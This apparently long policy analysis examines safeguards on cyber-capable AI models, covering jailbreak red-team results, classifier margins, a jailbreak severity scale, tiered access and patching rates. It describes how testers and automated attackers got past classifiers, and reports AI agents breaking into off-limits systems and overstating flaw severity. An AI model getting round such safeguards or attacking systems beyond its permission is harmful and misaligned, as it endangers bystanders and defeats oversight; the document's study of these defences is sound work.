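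Monitoring patterns across requests matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a disguised request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2% per account, and the attacker needs around 50 accounts on average. That would stop most amateurs, but the proxy services that resold Claude routinely replaced closed accounts.

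The final layer is retraining the classifiers after someone finds a way around them. This took Anthropic about two weeks after the Amazon report. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so a variation might succeed more often. Anthropic also announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

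### What the safety margin does

No classifier can judge every request exactly, so the provider has to decide how far below the danger level to start blocking. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and they become dangerous at about 80. If it blocks everything from 80 up, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points gets a dangerous request of 85 through. If it blocks from 50 up, the same disguise only lets through requests below 60, which are harmless. An attacker would have to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a dangerous request through.

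For Fable 5, the band between 50 and 80 includes much of what Anthropic classes as low-risk: scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols, and finding flaws that other tools can find. A jailbreak that stays inside this band gives an attacker almost no uplift, because the same help is available elsewhere.

The margin also blocks harmless work, and Anthropic has narrowed it in places. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August change cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. In September Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. In the invented example, each such change moves the blocking line closer to 80, where weaker disguises become dangerous, unless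 the classifier's scores have also become more accurate.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Once a jailbreak is strong enough to cross the margin, the harm depends largely on how many tasks it unlocks. In 2025 Anthropic used the term "highly effective universal jailbreaks" for those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, emphasises that these jailbreaks let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so getting a chatbot to say one offensive thing does not count.

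For an attacker, narrow and universal jailbreaks differ mostly in how much work they take. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, needed five days to adapt one narrow jailbreak to the launch version of Fable 5's defences. If an attack had six blocked steps and each needed its own five-day jailbreak, the attacker would need a month of skilled work before starting. A universal jailbreak may take longer to find, but it unlocks all six steps, and the finder can reuse it or sell it.

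### Tests before the launch

Most testers tried to get the model to complete realistic attacks, such as building ransomware or taking over a computer. Anthropic chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. Several testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

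| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
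| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one narrow jailbreak, about five on a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with any single harmful request |

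A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. Anthropic's headline figure of over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak comes from its public bounty, whose participants never attacked Fable 5. The system they attacked used the same classifier but a different probe, because each model's activations differ. The figures also imply an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, so most people were probably making quick tries. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and real attackers may be able to do both. The private bounty targeted Fable 5, but it was short and received far fewer submissions.

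The automated attacker partly fills this gap. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training that could break a task into smaller pieces and restart or rewind whenever Fable 5 blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and could have been legitimate. Because Anthropic ran the same test on all three models, the large drop is better evidence of improvement than the number of hours different groups of people spent on attacks.

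In the test with 30 public jailbreaks, Fable 5 helped with none of the single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. This result is most informative about amateurs, who are likely to copy a jailbreak from the internet. It is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who can invent their own.

AISI's result is the least reassuring. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, where it sometimes unlocked several harmful steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a full attack, but thought that changes then in progress might make this possible. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test with new methods, and that the time taken should not be used to compare Fable 5 with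 other models.

A few specialists got further in days than the bounty's participants did in roughly 1,000 hours, so total hours are a poor measure of how hard a system is to break. The result also shows why providers should investigate small bypasses, which others may be able to extend. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red-teamers, and AISI's progress came close to that limit. In late October, AISI's list of publications still had no final report on Fable 5's safeguards, so outsiders could not tell whether the planned changes had worked.

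### Results on other developers' models

AISI got further against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those where the model carried out a task over many steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 hardly needed a jailbreak, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

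AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period, with evaluations going back to November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Davies reports that for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

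Davies also found that more capable models are hardly any more resistant to jailbreaks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and he attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards. A provider therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak because it is more capable.

Attack methods are improving too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards. Its team got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Fable 5's defences therefore look stronger than those AISI had broken, although a larger or more patient team might have succeeded.

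### Tests since the launch

An independent study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), ran hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims. Three AI judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and methods that only disguised the wording almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure, and the study concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than overall averages suggest. The aims fall into ten categories of harm, so some successes may be in areas that Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover. Franco (2026), from the same institute, later extended the study to Fable 5.1.

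Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. 10a Labs sent the model more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable in an attack. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, used its own automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

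In about 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and could not produce a complete working exploit with that model alone. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but in each one a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it did not report testing this.

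In the same document, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This is weaker than its June claim that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, because a critical jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to find and kept secret could be rated below critical.

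### Grading a jailbreak

The term "critical" comes from a draft scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Developers have had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is, and governments have had none for deciding when to act. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
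- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. They cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

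Under Anthropic's replication test, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. That makes it a CJS-0. It would score higher on breadth, since the technique worked on several flaws, and probably high on discoverability, since Amazon's researchers found it within two days of the release. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge, because Moussouris says the researchers took several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into test scripts.

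The grade therefore depends entirely on the capability gain, and Anthropic's test measured that only for the flaws in Amazon's report, which by Moussouris's account were all known or planted. The same technique might have led Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss, which would justify a higher score. To settle this, someone would have to try the technique on code with difficult, unpublished flaws. The proposed scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides could not agree on how serious the finding was, because it makes clear that this is the test to run.

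By September, the finding might not have counted as a jailbreak, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 let anyone use it to find flaws in source code and write inputs that demonstrate them. Amazon's researchers had got something close to that from Fable 5.

### If one failure exposes everything

Fable 5's classifiers block access to the model's abilities without removing them. A universal jailbreak would therefore give the public something close to Mythos 5, which produced ten times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, defends Anthropic's strict filters by arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, not unrestricted access to Mythos. But that comparison also supports an objection to relying on filters, because if the public had only Opus 4.8, no jailbreak could give them abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.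 Nor could a jailbreak unlock a dangerous skill that the developer had successfully removed from a model during training.

Anyone who stole Mythos 5's weights would escape the classifiers, which run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. An access ban does not reduce the risk of theft, because the weights remain on the same servers.

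At launch, Anthropic wrote that it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. If that works, a few people get access to the full capability for a short time when the safeguards fail.

Whether layered safeguards hold depends mainly on F, the average time attackers need to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and T, the time the provider needs to notice and repair it. The model is exposed for a share T/(F + T) of the time. If every attacker gets the jailbreak at once, and no attack succeeds at other times, this share is e.

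Suppose that F is 60 days and T is 14 days, about as long as the June repair took. Then e is 14/74, or about 0.19. In the earlier invented example, safeguards did better than a ban when e was below about 0.39 in software and about 0.11 in biology, so an e of 0.19 favors safeguards in software and a ban in biology. With a 14-day repair, safeguards do better only if F is at least 22 days in software and 113 days in biology. If attackers needed only the seven hours that Davies reports, the provider would have to notice and repair each jailbreak within about four and a half hours for safeguards to do better even in software.

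F appears to be long for Fable 5. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about five days before the launch, or in 74 hours on Fable 5.1. Updates to the safeguards also slow attackers down. The company's narrow jailbreak stopped working on the launch version, and the company spent five days adapting it before it worked again. But AISI's progress in about two days suggests that a better-equipped group, such as state hackers, might need only weeks.

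T is harder to estimate. Amazon told Anthropic about its bypass, so the two weeks include no time for detection. A criminal would keep a jailbreak secret, so the provider would have to find it in its own records. That works only if the monitoring catches jailbreaks that get past the classifiers. The two may share weaknesses if the provider trains them on similar examples, and no published test shows how often Fable 5's monitoring catches jailbreaks that its classifiers miss. Monitoring also covers only the provider's own models. In the four sessions where Trajectory Labs got a working exploit, it did part of the work on another model, where Anthropic would not normally see it.

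An attack can also be over before monitoring catches it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. Repairing the classifier a day later would prevent further exploits but would not remove the one already written.

Outsiders can check these conditions only if providers give them access. AISI's work on Fable 5 revealed a weakness that Anthropic's other testers had not reported. In September, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic names only its own staff and private companies as testers of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Those companies have an incentive to find jailbreaks, but Anthropic selects most of them and decides what to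 publish.

All of Anthropic's robustness tests described here concern hacking. Anthropic's case for relying on repair is weaker in biology, where even a brief failure could have permanent consequences. A person who has obtained a method for making a pathogen keeps it after the provider fixes the classifier.

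## Who gets in under tiered access, and does it favour defenders?

Under tiered access, a provider can loosen its filters for vetted users and keep them strict for the public. Vetted defenders can do more than a ban or a tight classifier would allow, but so can any attacker who passes as a defender.

### How OpenAI vets security users

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the scheme's three levels in May 2026:

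- Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got the same model with filters that blocked less. They could use it to review code, analyse malicious software and check that a patch works.
- A smaller group, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming.

At the second level, OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, plant malicious software or break into other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less.

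OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The user first asks for working code that exploits the flaw, which a defender might need to test a repair. At the default level, a filter flags the request, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a script that checks whether the installed version is affected. At the second level, a verified defender gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. At the second level, the model declines and suggests ways to check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and tries it on a local test server.

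OpenAI can't tell from the second request whether the user owns the website, so it has to rely on what it knows about the account. It verifies users' identities, asks for legal attestations, limits them to approved uses and monitors their work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

OpenAI has also tightened its rules on account security. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on protections against phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a login. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on systems had such protections. Since September 1, every individual account in the scheme has needed a hardware security key, a device that the user must have to log in. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they don't stop the rightful owner from misusing the account.

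### The current tiers

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were running into refusals from the leading models. That month OpenAI split access into two tiers under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from a general model for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security.

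OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. The test covered only advanced work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as reviewing code.

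One of OpenAI's examples shows how heavily the Red tier depends on vetting. A user asks, without giving a reason, for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and reads a browser's stored login data. Either a penetration tester or a thief might need such a tool. Of the four versions in the table, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complies.

The latest Red model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few approved customers on November 5. OpenAI planned to open it to all Red customers over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). By default, the company accepts requests from customers' own software only if they come from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

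OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. In May, the top tier offered little more than fewer refusals. It may now also offer a more capable model, which would make a vetting mistake more harmful.

### Who chooses the users

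Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. The first included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Later applicants had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The White House also approved a list of members before the June dispute. After the shutdown, the Commerce Secretary decided which US organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 first.

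In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security staff looser filters on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which included Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* names them Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access. Organisations with enterprise or developer accounts can apply for any of the three.

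Anthropic reviews the applications itself and keeps some uses blocked for every participant, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. In July, Anthropic also required participants to let it retain their data so that it could monitor them after vetting.

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's June plan lifted only the biology and chemistry safeguards for them. A biologist who passed the check, or anyone who stole that biologist's account, would therefore get no extra help with hacking.

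On September 30, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon entirely from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders the model without cybersecurity guardrails. OpenAI took a narrower approach with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but reserve its most advanced security features for testers. By November, OpenAI was offering more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

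In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers, and it objected to making this kind of approval permanent. The limit applied to the entire model, so a company that wanted Sol for ordinary office work also had to wait. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July.

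| Scheme | Who chooses | Users | What they may do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, with White House involvement | About 50 in April; expansion to roughly 200 announced in June | Find and fix software flaws with Mythos | Tolomia |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Selected biologists | Biology and chemistry work that the public version blocks | Anthropic |
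| Gemini 4 Argon (Fairwind) | Google | Vetted defenders | Security work without cyber guardrails | Shao |
| Astra's advanced security features | OpenAI | A small group of testers | Security work that the public version blocks | Fried |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | A handful of customers at first | Authorized flaw research and exploit development | Shao |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June preview | US government | Roughly 20 customers | General use with safeguards | AsiaOne |

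### Giving defenders the capability first

The security schemes follow a strategy called differential access, in which defenders get a capability first and attackers get it later or never. Besides keeping criminals out, the provider has to work out which defenders protect the most people and help them use the model.

How widely to open a capability depends on how dangerous it is. The least dangerous can go to everybody, perhaps with discounts or training for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them. More dangerous ones can go to users who are identified and monitored. The most dangerous might go only to a very small group, which could use them to test other organisations' defences for them.

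Choosing which defenders get access means judging how much depends on an organisation and whether it can use the model securely. A large browser maker does well on both. A water utility is just as important to the people it serves, but it may have one overworked technician and nowhere safe to run such a model. The provider can help the utility through a security company, or scan the utility's systems and share the results without giving it the model.

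Differential access works only if vetting is reliable, partners keep the model secure, enough of the important defenders are included, and their fixes reach users before the capability spreads. In the invented example with few substitutes, a ban yielded +46, and defenders lost 30 units of protection. If the provider keeps the ban for the public but admits defenders who supply half of that protection, they recover 15 units and the result rises to +61, the same as for general release with safeguards. This assumes that no attacker gets in with them.

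The best argument for starting with a short list is that a few dozen companies that write widely used software might supply half the protection. Each repair they make helps all their users, so the scheme could reach that level without including half of all defenders.

Glasswing's record on timing is mixed. In October, six months after the project began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Four weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That ended the first members' head start in network attacks after about seven months, before Anthropic thought the work was done.

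### Who has to wait

Most defenders were outside these schemes when they began. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers might eventually need advanced security tools, according to SecurityBrief. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's planned membership in June was one in a thousand of them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* justifies going slowly on the grounds that no developer the company knew of had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities.

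The early places also went disproportionately to large US companies. The US agency that helps protect critical systems had no access to Mythos Preview in its first two weeks, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that the June order showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. It predicts that other countries will respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones. That would work against differential access, because more demand for open-weight models would give their developers a reason to release stronger ones.

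The allies' position is partly the fault of governments, not of tiered access. Many of the organisations on the White House's approved list for Mythos Preview were overseas, and Anthropic said later expansions would also include foreign organisations. A provider can vet a French hospital's security team much as it would an American one, unless the provider's government forbids it.

Small organisations can benefit without having access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which partner security companies use the models on their customers' behalf. The partners agree the limits of each job with the customer, and only the partners have access to the model. This lets the scheme help more organisations without adding thousands of accounts that someone could steal. But the named partners are mostly large companies such as Accenture,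 IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and many small utilities and schools may not be able to afford their services.

Anthropic offers some help for free. It scans open-source projects on request and sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. For a volunteer who maintains one widely used program, a free scan may be more useful than an account because they don't have to learn the tool or pass a check, though they still have to fix whatever the scan finds.

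These measures address the complaint about small maintainers better than the one about public services. A hospital that installs updates gets a browser company's fixes automatically, but those fixes don't correct the hospital's own badly configured network, which someone has to examine on site. The Anthropic engineers might do that for some operators, but probably not for thousands.

### Companies and officials as gatekeepers

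RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. Its main complaint is about accountability: who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. It reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access a developer has given them.

The Stimson Center, a US foreign policy research organisation, argues in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems. For example, the administration was tightening control over AI models while proposing to cut $700 million from the main US civilian cybersecurity agency's budget. The Center concedes, however, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

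The provider also has a commercial interest in these decisions. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to businesses, and cites a forecast that companies worldwide would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026. A provider might favour a large customer over a small organisation that protects more people. It could also refuse a security company because it competes with the provider's own products, and the company would find it hard to prove that this was the reason if the provider had not published its criteria.

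Governments can be less open than companies about how they choose who gets access. When the administration chose Sol's first customers, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI and Anthropic at least publicly describe their tiers and let people apply.

Toh and Jain compare three ways of setting tiers. Developers can set their own, which is fast, but nobody outside verifies them. Regulators can write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, that follow common international criteria. They compare this to how the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate.

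Such a body would probably be too slow to approve every applicant, since closed models lead open-weight models in hacking by only months. It could instead publish the criteria, let providers apply them, and hear appeals from rejected applicants. That would answer most of RUSI's complaint without delaying the first defenders. It would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because one company would still own the model and could withdraw it.

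### Stolen accounts, misuse and accidents

The leak of Mythos Preview through a contractor shows that outsiders can get into even a small scheme. OpenAI's security keys and approved networks make this harder, but a criminal can still bribe an employee or pose as a security firm. Identity checks help mostly by making misuse easier to trace and punish, which is a much stronger deterrent to a penetration tester with a career to lose than to a foreign intelligence officer with a false identity.

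Vetted users can also do harm by accident. An agent working for an honest defender could break into a bystander's systems, as OpenAI's own agents did to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore built a test that gives the model a difficult task in an environment with other systems that are easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked off-limits systems in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added its safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did.

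That is a large improvement, and the rates may be lower in ordinary work because the test was meant to tempt the model. But a customer may run an agent many thousands of times. At a rate of 0.07%, 10,000 runs under the test's conditions would produce about seven violations.

There are no comparable figures for deliberate misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in its August announcement that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, including misuse, but didn't report how many vetted users have misused them. The Mythos Preview leak provides little evidence about misuse by vetted users, because Anthropic had never vetted most of the people involved.

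Even a clean record would be weak evidence at this scale. If Anthropic watched 200 member organisations and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or three in every 200, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that Anthropic would have noticed every case.

Three could be enough to do more harm than vetted access prevents. In the earlier example, each determined attacker did 5.5 units of harm a month, so three more would do 16.5 units, more than the 15 units of protection that the vetted defenders recovered. The margin is smaller when the public already has a version with precise safeguards. In that example, those safeguards reduced defenders' protection by only 3 units, so a vetted tier could recover at most 3, and one determined attacker who got in would do more harm than that. The real loss to defenders may be much larger, since the filters block the advanced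 work that specialists need.

Providers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many applicants they approve and refuse, how many accounts they later suspend, and why. Until they do, the case for admitting an organisation that maintains widely used software is stronger than the case for admitting another penetration tester. A malicious user would do similar damage with either account, but a single repair by the maintainer can protect millions of people.

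## What do bans and safeguards cost legitimate users?

The June shutdown took Fable 5 away from all its users for about 18 days. Before that, Anthropic's filters had diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. At that rate, and with steady traffic, the filters would take at least 360 days to affect as many sessions as the shutdown did. Fortune (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 stayed available during the shutdown, so users had the same fallback in both cases. But this comparison treats every session as equally valuable, and the filters mostly affect security staff and biologists.

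### What defenders did with Mythos

Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the order arrived, so the published results come from its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The best known is the Firefox release that fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's automated searches had mainly relied on fuzzing, which covers some parts of the code poorly. Skilled researchers find what fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but this is slow and few people can do it. Mozilla found no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. It also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it concludes that defenders can eventually find all the flaws in a program like Firefox.

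Comparing the later scan with the earlier Opus 4.6 scan, which led to only 22 fixes, overstates what defenders lost in June. The two scans were separate efforts, and defenders still had Opus 4.8, which is two versions newer than Opus 4.6.

The internet company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws but did not fully work out how an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into one serious attack. It also wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, ran it, and tried again if the test failed. Security teams get more reports of suspected flaws than they can easily check, so a working demonstration saves them a lot of time.

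Anthropic reported gains at other partners. One Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic picked these examples, and they don't show how a typical partner did.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter against the export controls. It had over 40 signatories on the evening of June 14 (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and 54 the next day (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, 2026). SC Media later counted 126, and by June 16 there were nearly 150 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

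The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter contradicted itself. The two arguments are in tension, because defenders can use those other models too.

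Both claims can be true if they refer to different abilities. The substitutes matched Fable 5 at the code review described in Amazon's report, but not Mythos 5 at building the complete attacks that vetted defenders use to test their systems. Stamos himself said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find all the security bugs. Defenders among the general public therefore lost a model that was probably not much better than its substitutes at the security work it would do. Members of Project Glasswing lost more, but as Korman pointed out, most defenders never had access to Mythos.

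### Finding is not fixing

A flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and fixes have been slow. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public ledger, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and may gain from the attention, but its chief executive had signed the open letter, so the company is hardly hostile to defenders using these models.

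Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes on its dashboard, which covers open-source software:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
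| Patched | 629 |

According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by the first count and 4% by the second.

Human labor limits the pace both before and after a flaw is reported. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of the 6,009 that the firms confirmed. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything.

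Some of those reports waste maintainers' time. Anthropic sent 45 to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that he had published 34 of them, of which he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. Claude also tends to overstate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Volunteers who have to check false alarms have less time for real repairs, so the number of flaws a model reports overstates its defensive value.

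Carefully verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that does this, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

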